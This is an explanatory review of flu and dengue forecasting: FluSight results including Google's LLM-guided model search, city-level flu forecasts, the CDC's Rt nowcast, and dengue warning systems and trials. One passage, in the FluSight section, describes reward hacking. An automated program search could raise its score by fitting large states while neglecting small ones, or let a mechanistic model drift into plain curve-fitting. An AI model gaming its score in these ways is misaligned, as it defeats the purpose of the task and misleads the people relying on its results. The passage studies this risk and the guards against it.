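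Locking live forecasts at a deadline removes the doubt, because a forecast submitted on 17 December cannot draw on admissions from the week ending 27 December, whatever data the model was trained on. The deadline also solves the problem of revised data, since every team works from the same preliminary figures, and the problem of choosing among 14 winners, since each team has to decide by then what to enter. Prediction markets have the same advantage. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if, for example, flu reaches a certain level, and the price on a given day is a forecast that nobody can alter later. Researchers at the University of Iowa ran such markets for flu in the 2000s.

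### The live test

Google was one of many teams that submitted forecasts for the 2025–26 season. The CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026) lists Google_SAI-FluEns among the models contributing to that week's forecasts. A second Google model, Google_SAI-FluBoostQR, appears in Delphi's *Recent scores* (2026), a public scoring page from a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University. Because the hub publishes every entry, outsiders like Delphi could check the scores during the season.

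Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026) reported the results on 15 May, just before the last FluSight round, in *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search*. The system wrote several types of model for flu, COVID-19 and RSV, and the team combined them into an ensemble for each disease. These ensembles matched or outperformed the official hub ensembles throughout. The RSV result is interesting because there was little past data to learn from (a "cold start"). Four days later, Dorfman and Brenner (2026), in *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)*, published a chart in which Google ranked first for all three diseases on average accuracy over the season.

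Google did these analyses itself, and the public leaderboards that seemed to support them were not fully independent. Nicholas Reich, the University of Massachusetts biostatistician who runs the flu and COVID-19 leaderboards, is a consultant on the project, as Google Research (2026) discloses, and a co-author of the paper by Martinson and colleagues. RSV had no public leaderboard. Google joined the COVID-19 hub only in late 2025, so by May its live record there covered about half a year and no summer wave.

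The CDC published its *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026) on 30 September. The same day, Shamsi (2026) announced in *Google's AI ranks #1 for predicting flu hospitalizations* that Google's model had the best score. The CDC's official ensemble came seventh of the 39 models and was one of only 12 that beat the baseline in every jurisdiction.

Google's win over the official ensemble is a bit less remarkable than it sounds. If Google came first and the ensemble seventh, five other models also beat the ensemble in 2025–26, whereas only one did in 2023–24. Several teams therefore found something that the median of all the models missed. The ensemble also included Google's forecasts, so it was not a separate competitor.

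Google's first place is more impressive when compared with the other individual teams. It won in its first season, although Hines and colleagues had found that experience in the contest helps. But the project's adviser had long experience of forecast hubs and came from the same university as the model that won in 2023–24, and its search could start from methods that other teams had spent years developing. The result is good evidence that a language model and an automatic search can match or beat expert teams at building a forecasting model when the task, data and score are already well defined. It is much weaker evidence that such a system would work for a new disease with messy data and no agreed score.

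The comparison also covers only one season. Flu rises in most states within a few weeks of one another, so the 50 states are not 50 separate tests, and a model that happens to suit one winter will do well in almost all of them. A mechanistic model had the best score in 2022–23 and a machine-learning model in 2023–24, but neither type became the reliable winner afterwards. A second good season would be more convincing than any further analysis of the first.

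Martinson and colleagues also studied *reward hacking*, which means raising a score in a way that defeats its purpose. This is an obvious risk for a system that tries thousands of programs and keeps those that score best. In controlled experiments on past data, they varied parts of the set-up and concluded that measuring errors on a logarithmic scale "prevents reward hacking".

If the search used plain counts, a program could get an excellent score by fitting California, Texas and Florida closely, even with poor forecasts for Wyoming and Vermont, and the search would keep it. With logarithms, this shortcut would not work, because a forecast of half the true figure is penalised as much in Wyoming as in Texas. But a search that tries thousands of programs on the same past weeks can still settle on one that fits the quirks of those weeks, which is another reason to trust the live result more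 than the score that ERA optimises.

The team also added an automated judge that checks whether each program follows the scientific theory it is supposed to implement. The score can't detect this, because a program meant to represent how infection spreads could turn, over successive rewrites, into ordinary curve-fitting with epidemiological variable names, and its forecasts might even improve. That would matter little for forecasting next week's admissions, but a health department couldn't use the program to estimate the effect of closing schools, because a fitted curve contains nothing that a school closure could change.

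### Missed turning points

As in 2022–23, the forecasts got worse in 2025–26 when admissions were changing fast. Flu admissions began to climb in mid-November and peaked nationally in the week ending 27 December, at more than 40,000. The CDC found that the ensemble's intervals, even the 95% ones, missed the increases in late December and the falls in mid-January. In 2023–24, the 50% intervals had similarly missed the rise in November and the fall in January, and coverage was lowest on 30 December 2023, at the peak.

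Peaks are hard to forecast partly because the data just before a peak look like the data in the middle of a rise. Suppose a state's weekly admissions have gone from 500 to 700 to 980, growing by 40% a week. The next figure could be about 1,370 if growth continues or 900 if the epidemic has peaked, and those three numbers don't show which it will be. A cautious forecaster can cover both possibilities with a very wide interval, but the WIS penalizes that width in all the weeks when no turn comes. Taking the median of many models doesn't help either, because if most predict continued growth and a few predict a peak, the median will follow the majority.

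The errors go in both directions, so there is no simple correction. *Multi-model forecasting of respiratory disease activity in Germany during the 2024–2025 season* (Schienle, 2026) describes a live German hub in which most models beat simple benchmarks. But many of the models predicted curves that were too flat and turned down too early. For hospital admissions with severe respiratory infections, they predicted that the decline would start in late January, but it started in mid-February. Christmas also led some models to overestimate current illness in early January. The hub's ensemble was among the best forecasts, but unlike ensembles in earlier projects, it did not consistently beat the individual models.

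A season-long average hides most of this, because only a handful of the roughly 26 weeks between the first and last FluSight rounds of 2025–26 were near a turning point. The logarithm adds to the effect by giving a 20% miss in a quiet April week the same weight as a 20% miss at Christmas. This is fair for comparing forecasters across big and small states, but someone who has to find nurses for the last week of December would care much more about the Christmas miss. Google could therefore have placed first while missing the same turns as the ensemble. The evaluations also didn't look at what hospitals did with the forecasts, so the contest can't show whether a 10% better score helps patients.

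In October 2026 the CDC introduced a forecasting tool for respiratory viruses that can predict flu peaks up to three weeks early, according to WSB-TV's *The CDC says it can now predict flu surges earlier than ever* (2026). The 2026–27 season is its first real test. If the tool can predict peaks that early in live use, it would fix the most persistent weakness in FluSight's record.

### Why the state results may not carry over to cities

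All of the 2025–26 results are for states or the whole country, and evidence from 2023–24 suggests that smaller places are harder to forecast. That season, models generally had better relative WIS in populous jurisdictions such as Texas and California than in smaller ones such as Alaska and Puerto Rico. Because relative WIS adjusts for how well the baseline does in each place, this gap means that sophisticated models improve less on the simple baseline where there are fewer patients. This may also apply to cities, most of which have far fewer flu admissions than Texas.

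State totals also smooth out differences in timing. If flu peaks in Houston two weeks before it peaks in El Paso, the Texas curve will be flatter and more regular than either city's. A forecast can then be very good for Texas but wrong about the local peaks that hospitals in both cities need to plan for.

An automatic system could still prove more useful for cities than for states. A few dozen teams can cover 50 states, but they don't have enough people to build and maintain a model for each of several hundred metropolitan areas. Martinson and colleagues cite this shortage as a reason for building the system, and Google Research hopes it will extend to more places and newer diseases. So far the argument is only about saving labour, because Google's live forecasts in 2025–26 stopped at the state level. Dudley and Eisenberg mentioned in 2025 that a new hub for metropolitan forecasts was in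 development, which would allow the same kind of locked test for cities.

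## Flu forecasts for individual US metropolitan areas

Researchers were making live flu forecasts for individual cities long before work on that hub began. In the 2012–13 season, the epidemiologist Jeffrey Shaman and colleagues made them for 108 US cities. Kim, Pasco and colleagues (2026), in *Local Influenza Forecasts Outperform State-Level Forecasts in the United States*, cite that work as evidence that forecasters can reliably predict features such as the timing of a city's peak.

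Shaman's group used a compartment model in which flu spreads more easily in dry air, and corrected it with new data every week. The computer runs several hundred simulated epidemics, each with different guesses about how many people are susceptible and how fast flu spreads. When a new weekly figure z arrives, it moves the average of the simulations towards that figure:

$$\bar{x}_{new} = \frac{\sigma^2_{obs}}{\sigma^2_{obs}+\sigma^2_{sim}}\,\bar{x}_{sim} + \frac{\sigma^2_{sim}}{\sigma^2_{obs}+\sigma^2_{sim}}\,z.$$

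Here σ²_obs is the variance of the error in the data and σ²_sim is the variance among the simulations. If the simulations average a flu level of 1.0% with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the reported level is 1.5% with a standard deviation of 0.4, the new average is 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 1.5, or 1.1%. The computer then adjusts the quantities nobody can observe, such as the number of people still susceptible, and continues the simulations to the end of the season.

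The formula helps explain why small places are hard to forecast. Their data are noisier, so new figures must get less weight, and the forecast depends more on the initial guesses. Underestimating the noise makes the forecast follow random jumps in the data.

### New York's boroughs and neighbourhoods

Yang, Olson and Shaman (2016), in *Forecasting Influenza Outbreaks in Boroughs and Neighborhoods of New York City*, tested the method on areas smaller than a city. They made separate retrospective forecasts for the five boroughs and for 42 neighbourhoods of about 200,000 people each. The forecasts covered seven outbreaks between 2008 and 2013, including both waves of the 2009 pandemic. The study used the city's emergency department data, as did the earlier check of Google Flu Trends that Olson led.

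The boroughs' flu curves had an average correlation of 0.96. The average for neighbourhoods was 0.92, but some pairs were as low as 0.35, and peaks could be weeks apart. The neighbourhood data were so noisy that several weeks could have nearly the same level of flu, which made the exact peak week less meaningful. The team therefore scored the forecasts on when flu would first reach a given level, and counted a forecast as right if it was within a week of the true date.

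Forecasts that the season would start in one week were right 82% of the time, but forecasts that flu would reach a level typical of a peak in one week were right only 28.5% of the time. These figures combine the borough and neighbourhood forecasts. Most of the forecasts beat a baseline that averaged similar outbreaks, even though the baseline could use outbreaks that happened after the one it was forecasting.

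The researchers also tested linking the areas through commuting. In the borough forecasts, the links raised accuracy by 1.8 percentage points for both the start of the outbreak and its total size. In the neighbourhood forecasts, they raised accuracy by 4 points for the start, but lowered it by 1.3 points for the length of the outbreak and 2.4 points for its size. Yang and colleagues suspected that the links spread noise between neighbourhoods. When they smoothed the neighbourhood data over three or five weeks, the forecasts became substantially more accurate, and the linked model was nearly as accurate as the unlinked one. The smaller gap between the models supports their explanation, but the overall gain in accuracy doesn't prove it, because smoothed data are easier to predict with any model.

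Local data can also improve forecasts for a larger area. *Accurate influenza forecasts using type-specific incidence data for small geographic units* (Turtle, Riley and colleagues, 2021) used results from rapid flu tests in ten clusters of neighbouring counties over three seasons. Forecasting each county separately and adding up the forecasts was more accurate than fitting a model to the cluster's total. The paper's mechanistic models were also much better at predicting the number of positive tests for influenza A than the total number of tests, which includes tests of people with other infections.

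### A test in 173 metropolitan areas

Kim and colleagues measured how much accuracy a city without its own flu forecast loses by using its state's. They used the weekly share of emergency department visits due to flu, which the CDC publishes for many Health Service Areas. They kept the 173 areas, in 31 states, that had at least 250,000 people and usable data.

Flu activity in some metropolitan areas differed a lot from that in their states. In 2023–24, flu peaked nine weeks earlier in the region around Des Moines than in Iowa as a whole. Elsewhere, a local peak could be up to 2.8 times as high as the state's, or lower by a similar factor.

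The forecasting model was gradient-boosted quantile regression. *Flusion* (2024) describes its use in the University of Massachusetts model that won FluSight in 2023–24. The model adds up many small decision trees, each of which sorts the data with a few yes-or-no questions and adds a small correction to the forecast so far. To produce intervals as well as a single best guess, developers fit it separately for each quantile τ, a value that the outcome should fall below with probability τ. If q is the forecast and y the outcome, the penalty is

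$$L_\tau(y,q) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(y-q) & \text{if } y \ge q \\ (1-\tau)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y < q. \end{cases}$$

For the top of a 95% interval, τ is 0.975. A forecast that is one percentage point too low gets a penalty of 0.975, compared with 0.025 for one that is a point too high. The expected penalty is lowest when the forecast is a value that the outcome exceeds about one time in 40.

Kim and colleagues trained one model on the pooled data from all the areas and states. They made two forecasts for each area, one from the area's own data and one from the state's data, and scored both against what happened in the area.

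| Weeks ahead | Areas where the local forecast had the lower WIS | Average reduction in WIS | Coverage of 95% intervals, local | Coverage of 95% intervals, state-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.8% | 39.2% | 91% | 59% |
| 2 | 90.8% | 19.6% | 83% | 61% |
| 3 | 78.6% | 11.4% | 78% | 61% |
| 4 | 69.4% | 6.5% | 72% | 58% |

The advantage of local forecasts varied widely between areas. One week ahead, the reduction in WIS ranged from 6% to 77% across the middle 95% of areas. Three weeks ahead, the results ranged from a 45% reduction to a 12% increase. Local forecasts also had a smaller advantage when the researchers scored only the median forecast. Four weeks ahead, the local median had the smaller average error in only 53% of areas.

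The advantage probably shrinks because most of it comes from knowing the current local level of flu. If 6% of emergency visits in Texas are for flu but only 3% in a particular city, a forecast from state data starts 3 percentage points too high. Next week's level is usually close to this week's, so this error matters a lot one week ahead. Four weeks ahead, both forecasts depend mainly on whether the epidemic will keep growing or turn, which neither can predict well. The scores fit this explanation. Between one and four weeks ahead, average WIS almost tripled for the local forecasts, from 0.30 to 0.85 percentage points, but rose only from 0.57 to 0.93 for the state-based forecasts.

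If so, the 39% reduction overstates what a city would gain from a local forecasting system. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that officials may adjust a state forecast to recent local data while keeping its trend, and that their study did not test this. In the Texas example, an official could halve the state forecast, which would probably remove much of the local forecast's advantage one week ahead but wouldn't help in a city that peaks at a different time.

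The gain was largest in areas with a small share of their state's population, especially highly urban ones, and in states with many metropolitan areas. This is expected, because a metropolitan area with most of its state's people largely determines the state's flu curve. Kim and colleagues used these patterns to project the gains for all areas above 250,000 people, and the largest projected gains were in California, Texas and parts of the Southeast.

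The test was retrospective and could have been stricter. To forecast each of the three seasons from 2022–23 to 2024–25, the researchers trained the model on the other two seasons and the current season's data so far. The forecasts for 2022–23 therefore drew on data from the two following winters, which a real-time forecaster would not have had, so the absolute errors may be too low. The comparison between local and state-based forecasts is more reliable because both had the same advantage. Two simpler benchmark models showed similar gains from local data.

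The study leaves out areas with fewer than 250,000 people because their data were noisier. Each of the New York neighbourhoods in the 2016 study would have been near or below that limit. The evidence on how much population affects accuracy is mixed. Kim and colleagues cite *Forecastability of infectious disease time series*, in which White and León found larger forecast errors in places with smaller populations, but also note that published FluSight evaluations show no simple relationship between population and accuracy.

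Forecasting the share of emergency visits due to flu allows fair comparisons between areas of different sizes, but it is less useful to a hospital because it doesn't give the number of patients. If visits for other reasons fall over Christmas, the flu share rises even if no more people have flu.

### A live contest for metropolitan areas

The Flu MetroCast Hub, which began collecting forecasts in the 2025–26 season, can avoid the main weaknesses of the 173-area study because teams must submit their forecasts before the outcome is known. epiENGAGE, a joint team from the University of Texas at Austin and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, runs the hub. Two of its leading figures, Lauren Ancel Meyers and Nicholas Reich, are also authors of that study. The format described in epiENGAGE's *Flu MetroCast Hub 2025-2026 Guidelines* closely follows FluSight's.

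The data came from three sources:

- For areas in 11 states, including Texas, Georgia, Colorado and Massachusetts, the hub used the CDC's figures for the share of emergency visits due to flu.
- For seven regions of North Carolina, it used the same measure from the state's own surveillance system.
- For New York City, it used the city health department's figures for the share of emergency visits due to *influenza-like illness*.

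The New York target is broader than the others because it includes people who have a fever and cough but not flu. A wave of another respiratory virus could therefore raise it while flu was falling. This means New York's raw forecast errors are not directly comparable with Houston's, although relative WIS reduces the problem. However, New York updates its data daily, so forecasters can see part of the current week before the deadline.

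Separate data sources also made the hub less vulnerable to interruptions. The US government shutdown in October and November 2025 paused the CDC's data releases just before the first deadline on 19 November, so the organisers planned to collect only New York forecasts if it continued.

The hub also collected state forecasts, so its evaluators can ask the same question as Kim and colleagues, but using forecasts from several teams. The organisers committed to reporting scores during the season and to a pre-registered evaluation at the end, with the analysis plan fixed before they see the results. The guidelines describe these plans but contain no scores. A fair evaluation would include state forecasts adjusted to the latest local level, a comparison missing from Kim and colleagues' study. The CDC also plans to publish an evaluation of FluSight's state forecasts for emergency visits, which would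 show how well teams predict the same measure for larger populations.

Yarbrough (2026), in *UT Launches New Flu Forecasting Center With Support From CDC*, reports that the CDC has since awarded Meyers's Texas team a five-year funding agreement to set up a centre called COMPASS, one of six in a new national network. The team plans to model several flu strains at once, along with changes in immunity and vaccination. It will also explore hybrids in which AI finds patterns in the data while a mechanistic model represents how flu spreads. Such a hybrid could help with policy questions as well as forecasts, unlike gradient-boosted trees on their own.

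Meyers told Yarbrough that people can change the course of an epidemic but not the weather. This complicates scoring the forecasts. If a city responds to a forecast of a severe peak by vaccinating more people, and the peak is then mild, the forecast will get a bad score even though it was useful.

### The CDC's local site

The respiratory virus tool that the CDC announced in October 2026 sounds like it meets the demand for local forecasts. According to WSB-TV, the CDC says the tool identifies outbreak peaks two to three weeks earlier for states, and up to 1.5 weeks earlier for communities, than "earlier approaches". *CDC launches new respiratory virus tracker to predict local outbreaks* (Halliburton, 2026) links to the tool's site, the CDC's *Current Epidemic Trends (Based on Rt)* (2024).

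The site shows the probability that infections are growing now, which is a nowcast rather than a forecast. The CDC estimates this probability from daily emergency visits through the *time-varying reproduction number*, Rt, which is the average number of people each infected person is currently infecting. Infections are growing when Rt is above 1 and falling when it is below 1. The probability doesn't measure the size of the epidemic.

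The direction of a flu trend can mean little on its own. Halliburton reports that in October 2026 the site gave flu a probability of more than 99% of growing in Missouri, but the state had only 34 flu admissions in the first week of that month. The local estimates were less certain. A group of counties around Jefferson City had a 77% probability of growth, which the site labelled "likely growing", and a group northwest of Columbia had 58%, labelled "not changing". The CDC advises people to read the trends alongside other measures, such as the share of emergency visits, which the site's map also displays.

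A nowcast can still identify a peak earlier than other methods. Suppose flu infections in a city peak on 1 January. Emergency visits will peak some days later, because people take time to fall ill and seek care. An official watching weekly visit counts then needs at least one lower week, and probably two, to be confident that the peak has passed. An estimate of Rt that drops below 1 in early January could easily show this a week or more sooner, without predicting anything about the future. That would help a hospital decide when to stand down extra staff, but it would not have helped it prepare for the peak.

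Whether this explains the claim depends on what the CDC meant by "earlier approaches", which WSB-TV's account doesn't specify. They could be weekly counts or the CDC's previous method for estimating Rt. The CDC's technical explanation, *Behind the Model*, describes a hierarchical generalized additive model, which fits smooth curves to the data and shares information across areas. An earlier version describes different software, EpiNow2. A gain of 1.5 weeks over EpiNow2 would be much more impressive than the same gain over weekly counts. "Up to" 1.5 weeks is the best case, so the typical gain could be far smaller.

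CDC's *Partnership Spotlight* describes an evaluation with partners in New Mexico, which found that Rt estimates, used together with other measures, were a reliable early indicator of increases in COVID-19 transmission across the United States and in that state. The evaluation does not support a claim about flu peaks in metropolitan areas, because predicting a peak is a different problem from detecting an increase, and local data are noisier than state data.

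The CDC could test the claim fairly easily. It could save each week's estimates for every Health Service Area and, after the season, compare the date the estimates first indicated a peak in each area with the date a simple rule, such as two consecutive weeks of falling visits, would have done so. It would also need to count false alarms, because a method that signals a peak at every small dip will always be early.

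## Dengue early warning in tropical cities

Dengue epidemics follow the weather with a long delay, so forecasters aim to predict them three months or more ahead. Flu forecasts rarely extend beyond four weeks. The dengue virus spreads through the bites of *Aedes* mosquitoes, which breed in standing water, often in containers around homes. Rain creates more places to breed, and warmth helps the mosquitoes survive and speeds up the growth of the virus inside them. Infection then has to pass between mosquitoes and people several times before hospitals see a surge. *Forecast of Dengue Incidence Using Temperature and Rainfall* cites earlier work in Singapore, where temperature and rainfall affected dengue risk for up to 20 weeks, with the largest effects after three to four months.

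Health departments can use the warning time to send people to empty or treat water containers, hire staff and warn the public. Without a warning, they mostly react to reported cases. In Vietnam, the routine response is to spray insecticide within 200 metres of a case, although many infected people have no symptoms and can still infect mosquitoes. Hii, Rocklöv and colleagues (2012), in *Optimal Lead Time for Dengue Forecast*, examined how long Singapore had taken to control clusters of ten or more cases and suggested that about three months' warning would be enough.

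Dengue has four types, and infection with one gives lasting immunity only to that type. An epidemic therefore depends on which type is circulating and how many people have already had that type, as well as on the weather.

### Singapore's weekly forecasts

Singapore is a city-state, so its national dengue forecasts are also city forecasts. *Three-Month Real-Time Dengue Forecast Models* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2015) describes the system that the country's National Environment Agency uses, which has a separate regression for each of the next 12 weeks. The 226 candidate inputs include recent cases, temperature, humidity and the share of mosquito breeding sites that contain *Aedes aegypti*, the main carrier. The fitting procedure sets the weights of unhelpful inputs to zero, as ARGO's does for search terms.

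The team fitted the model to data from 2001 to 2010 and tested it on 2011 and 2012. Its average error was 17% one week ahead and 24% twelve weeks ahead, compared with 29% at twelve weeks for two standard statistical methods. The team did not report a simple baseline, such as repeating the latest count, so it's hard to say how much of the accuracy came from the weather and mosquito data.

The model's best-known success came in 2013, when Singapore had 22,170 cases, its largest epidemic up to that time. In late March the model predicted a peak of 863 cases in week 26, and the actual peak was 842 cases in week 25. A forecast from February also matched the later data almost perfectly. But at the start of the year the model had predicted only a mild rise, and at the end of April it predicted a decline, although the 95% interval of the April forecast included the later peak. A health department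 that looked only at the central forecast in late April could have scaled back its response too early.

The agency launched its annual dengue campaign in April that year, two months early, and used the forecasts to recruit field staff and manage hospital beds. Lee-Ching Ng, one of the model's developers, said in Seltenrich's *Singapore Success* (2016) that the public tires of constant warnings, so it helps to know when to intensify them. Officials found it harder to explain why the model expected a large epidemic, because an input's weight was often positive at one delay and negative at another. Higher temperatures mostly lowered the forecasts, contrary to the usual account of dengue and warmth.

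Shi and colleagues scored the forecasts by percentage error, which doesn't measure how many outbreaks the model would have detected or how many of its alarms would have been false.

### Counting alarms in Latin America and Vietnam

Two measures describe how well an alarm works. *Sensitivity* is the share of outbreaks the system predicted. *Precision*, which epidemiologists call positive predictive value, is the share of alarms followed by an outbreak. A system that always raises the alarm has perfect sensitivity but poor precision, so neither measure is very informative on its own.

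The Early Warning and Response System (EWARS), a toolkit that health districts in several countries have tried, uses signals such as unusual weather or an early rise in cases to warn of outbreaks. D-MOSS, which began operating in Vietnam in June 2019, combines several statistical models with 42 seasonal climate forecasts from the UK Met Office and can forecast up to six months ahead. *Performance evaluation of an operational dengue forecasting system (D-MOSS) in Vietnam* (Campbell, Colón-González and colleagues, 2026) checked the system's live forecasts for all 63 provinces and compared its alarms with published results for EWARS. The lowest scores for Colombia come from *Enabling countries to manage outbreaks*.

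| System | Places | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWARS, published range | Districts and municipalities in Mexico, Colombia, Brazil and Malaysia | 57–97% | 40–88% |
| EWARS, lowest scores in the Colombian study | Municipalities | 80% | 60% |
| D-MOSS, 2020 season | Provinces of Vietnam | 63–78% | 17–41% |

The much better scores for EWARS cannot be fairly compared with those for D-MOSS. The Colombian researchers chose the settings for each municipality by how well they scored, so the results overstate EWARS's accuracy unless the same settings work equally well in later years. EWARS also had an easier task. According to *The Early Warning and Response System (EWARS-TDR) for dengue outbreaks*, it predicted outbreaks in Colombia only three to five weeks ahead, which leaves little time to prepare, while the D-MOSS scores are for forecasts made in April for June to October.

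Even so, D-MOSS raised many false alarms. In this test, it raised an alarm when it estimated at least a 50% probability that cases would rise more than two standard deviations above their usual level. If those probabilities had been accurate, at least half of the alarms for a given province and month should have been right. The evaluation's high accuracy figures, which peak at 83–94%, are not very reassuring. In one of its four tests, only 18 of 285 monthly outcomes were outbreaks, so a system that never raised an alarm would have been right 94% of the time.

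D-MOSS did better at predicting the size of epidemics. Its typical error was 25.7 cases per 100,000 people, compared with 31.3 for a baseline that averaged the same month in earlier years. Campbell and colleagues emphasise that its advantage was largest five and six months ahead, but this is mostly because the baseline's error grew from 23.9 at one month to 35.4 at six. That growth is odd, because an average of past Septembers should be nearly the same whether it is calculated in August or in March. The months included in the comparison may have differed between lead times, so the long-range advantage is somewhat uncertain.

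D-MOSS's worst failure came in June 2022, when Vietnam had 63,220 dengue cases, the most in any month of the evaluation. Dengue peaked that month in 31 provinces, and D-MOSS predicted the timing correctly one month ahead in only one of them. The likely causes were lower immunity, because pandemic restrictions had reduced transmission, and a change in the dominant dengue type in some regions. D-MOSS had no data on either. In Malaysia, EWARS has used a change in the dominant type as an alarm signal, with a precision of 71–80%, but Vietnam doesn't collect data on dengue types everywhere.

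D-MOSS offers some evidence about cities because Hanoi and Ho Chi Minh City count as provinces. Its forecasts were accurate on every measure for Hanoi and on most measures for Ho Chi Minh City. Errors were relatively high in Dong Nai and Binh Duong, two provinces on the edge of Ho Chi Minh City with many commuters and a mix of suburbs and farmland, so city-wide accuracy may not extend to a city's outskirts. In June, OUCRU (2026), a research unit in Vietnam linked to the University of Oxford, announced a newer machine-learning forecasting platform that Ho Chi Minh City's disease-control centre helped develop.

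Local staff seem to want forecasts for smaller areas. *Early warning and response system (EWARS) for dengue outbreaks* reports that 34 health officers in Brazil, Malaysia and Mexico who had used EWARS for seven to ten months were generally satisfied with it and said forecasts should be for districts.

### Brazil's forecasting sprints

Brazil has annual dengue forecasting contests, called sprints, that are closer to FluSight. A consortium of the Infodengue warning system and the Mosqlimate data platform began holding them after a record epidemic in 2024. In the first, six teams forecast two seasons in five states, according to Fiocruz, the Brazilian health institute that helps lead Infodengue. *Infodengue-Mosqlimate Challenge 2025* (Coelho, 2025) reports that the second covered every state and attracted 15 teams with 19 models.

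The task was unusually hard. Under the 2025 rules, teams could use data only up to week 25 of a year, in June, and had to forecast weekly cases from week 41 to week 40 of the following year, which is 16 to 67 weeks after the last data point. Forecasts this far ahead would help a ministry decide how much insecticide to buy, but not which neighbourhood to visit.

The 2025 sprint tested the models on past seasons, from 2022–23 onwards, so the teams already knew how those epidemics had gone. The ensemble's forecast for the season that ended in early October 2026 is the stricter test, and the organisers can now score it. All of these forecasts are for states, not cities.

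### When a warning works

Dengue warnings are meant to prompt action that prevents an outbreak, but when that action works, all these scores count the warning as a false alarm. Flu forecasts mostly avoid this problem.

Suppose a system raises ten alarms, and six of them would have become outbreaks if nobody had done anything. Its true precision is 60%. Health workers spray after every alarm, and the spraying prevents half of the six outbreaks. Three outbreaks remain, so an evaluator who compares alarms with recorded cases gets a precision of 30%. In general, if *p* is the share of alarms that would have become outbreaks and *e* is the share of those that the response prevents, then

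$$\text{observed precision} = p\,(1 - e).$$

The better the response, the worse the system looks. If the spraying had prevented every outbreak, the observed precision would be zero.

Preventing predicted outbreaks also lowers measured sensitivity. Suppose eight outbreaks would have occurred without spraying, and the system predicted six of them (75%). If spraying prevented three of those six, the records would show five outbreaks, of which the system predicted three (60%).

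An observed precision of 30% could also mean that only three of the ten alarms would have been followed by outbreaks without spraying, and that the spraying did nothing. Records from one city can't distinguish between accurate warnings followed by effective spraying and mostly false warnings followed by ineffective spraying. Retraining on records from after a successful response could make the system worse, because the model will learn that hot, wet springs led to few cases and may stop warning about them.

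Campbell and colleagues could not correct for this, because nobody systematically records how local officials use D-MOSS. People at project workshops said they mostly used it to respond to cases expected in the next month, so the effect on longer-range scores is probably small. Pandemic restrictions, however, cut dengue in Vietnam by an estimated 34% between April and December 2020, so some of the false alarms from that April might have been right in a normal year.

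Singapore's 2013 forecast is hard to interpret for the same reason. If the early campaign had prevented many cases, the forecast of 863 should have been well above the actual count, but it was only 2% too high. Either the campaign made little difference or cases would have exceeded the forecast without it. The model may also have already allowed for a normal response, because it was trained on years in which Singapore always fought its outbreaks.

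A health department could get around this problem by recording a system's alarms for a few seasons without acting on them. This would measure the system's true precision but leave people unprotected if the alarms were good. Alternatively, the department could randomly choose which alarms to act on, which would show both how good the alarms are and what the response achieves.

### A randomised trial in the Mekong Delta

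Researchers in Vietnam, Australia and the United States are taking the second route, but are randomising districts instead of alarms. Southern Cross University's *Can dengue outbreaks be predicted?* announced the study in December 2025. Some districts in the Mekong Delta, in southern Vietnam, will use the E-Dengue warning system in their daily work from 2026 to 2028, while others continue with routine control. The University of Queensland's *A user-friendly digital prediction tool for dengue prevention* gives the trial dates as 2026–2027. The team will measure the number of dengue cases and outbreaks, as well as cost-effectiveness. One of its leaders told SBS News (*Trial aims to reduce dengue fever case numbers*) that the team hopes for 16–25% fewer cases than under routine practice.

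E-Dengue forecasts dengue one to three months ahead for each district. *A district-level ensemble model to enhance dengue prediction and control* (Areed, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared 72 models and combined five of them. In a retrospective test on 112 districts from 2017 to 2022, the ensemble classified 69% of outcomes correctly three months ahead, compared with 58% for a reference model. The gain was modest, and the ensemble performed poorly in 2019 and 2022, when the epidemics had unusual timing. The 69% includes quiet months correctly predicted as quiet, so it isn't the share of alarms that proved right.

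Getting people to act on the alarms may be the harder problem. From September to December 2025, the team piloted E-Dengue in An Giang and Tay Ninh provinces, where alerts prompted volunteers to visit homes and help residents remove mosquito larvae. *Barriers in operating proactive source reduction informed by an early warning system* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 15 officials, health workers and volunteers who took part. A doctor said that without instructions from the Ministry of Health, "we don't dare" to act. Others said that local leaders wanted to see cases cross an official threshold before spending money, which defeats the purpose of an early warning.

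Volunteers had three days to cover whole communities and found many homes empty during working hours. Many households were unwilling to empty their jars because they store rainwater to make up for an unreliable water supply. These problems would limit the benefit of even a perfect forecast.

Southern Cross University says that early action in the pilot provinces has already reduced outbreaks, but it gives no figures. Do and colleagues report a large, province-wide outbreak in Tay Ninh in 2025 and say that evidence of the effectiveness of such systems remains limited. The pilot could not establish whether early action reduced outbreaks, because it lasted only four months and had no randomised control group.

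Phung, Colón-González and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing adoptability and sustainability of digital prediction tools for climate-sensitive infectious disease*, explain why a trial of a warning system has to randomise whole areas. A warning goes to a health department rather than to individuals, so everyone the department serves is in the same trial group. The number of districts needed to detect the hoped-for effect depends on how much districts differ from one another.

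The districts with E-Dengue get a forecast and extra prevention work, and the others get neither, so even a clear fall in cases would not show whether the forecast helped. Sending volunteers out every May without a forecast might have worked just as well. A third group of districts with the same amount of extra work on fixed dates would show what the forecast adds.

### What a trial in a city has to solve

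Such a trial would be harder to run in a city, partly because infections cross cluster boundaries. *Entomological outcomes of cluster-randomised, community-driven dengue vector-suppression interventions in Kampong Cham province* describes a trial in Cambodian villages in which researchers kept each cluster at least 200 metres from the nearest outside household, because *Aedes aegypti* usually disperses 50 to 100 metres. Cities rarely have such gaps, and people travel much further than mosquitoes.

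This *spillover* makes a treatment look weaker than it is. Suppose early action cuts the risk of catching dengue in a district by 25%, and city residents catch 30% of their infections in other districts, half of which are in the treatment group. A resident of a treated district then has 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.875, or 79%, of the original risk. A resident of a control district has 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.875, or 96%, because visits to treated districts are also safer. The trial would measure a reduction of 18%, which it could easily miss if it were designed to detect 25%.

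The other difficulty is that outbreak years are rare. Campbell and colleagues put the usual gap between major epidemics in Vietnam at 10 to 12 years, so a three-year trial could cover only quiet seasons, with almost no outbreaks to warn of. Adding districts from the same city helps less than it seems to, because their outbreaks tend to occur in the same years.

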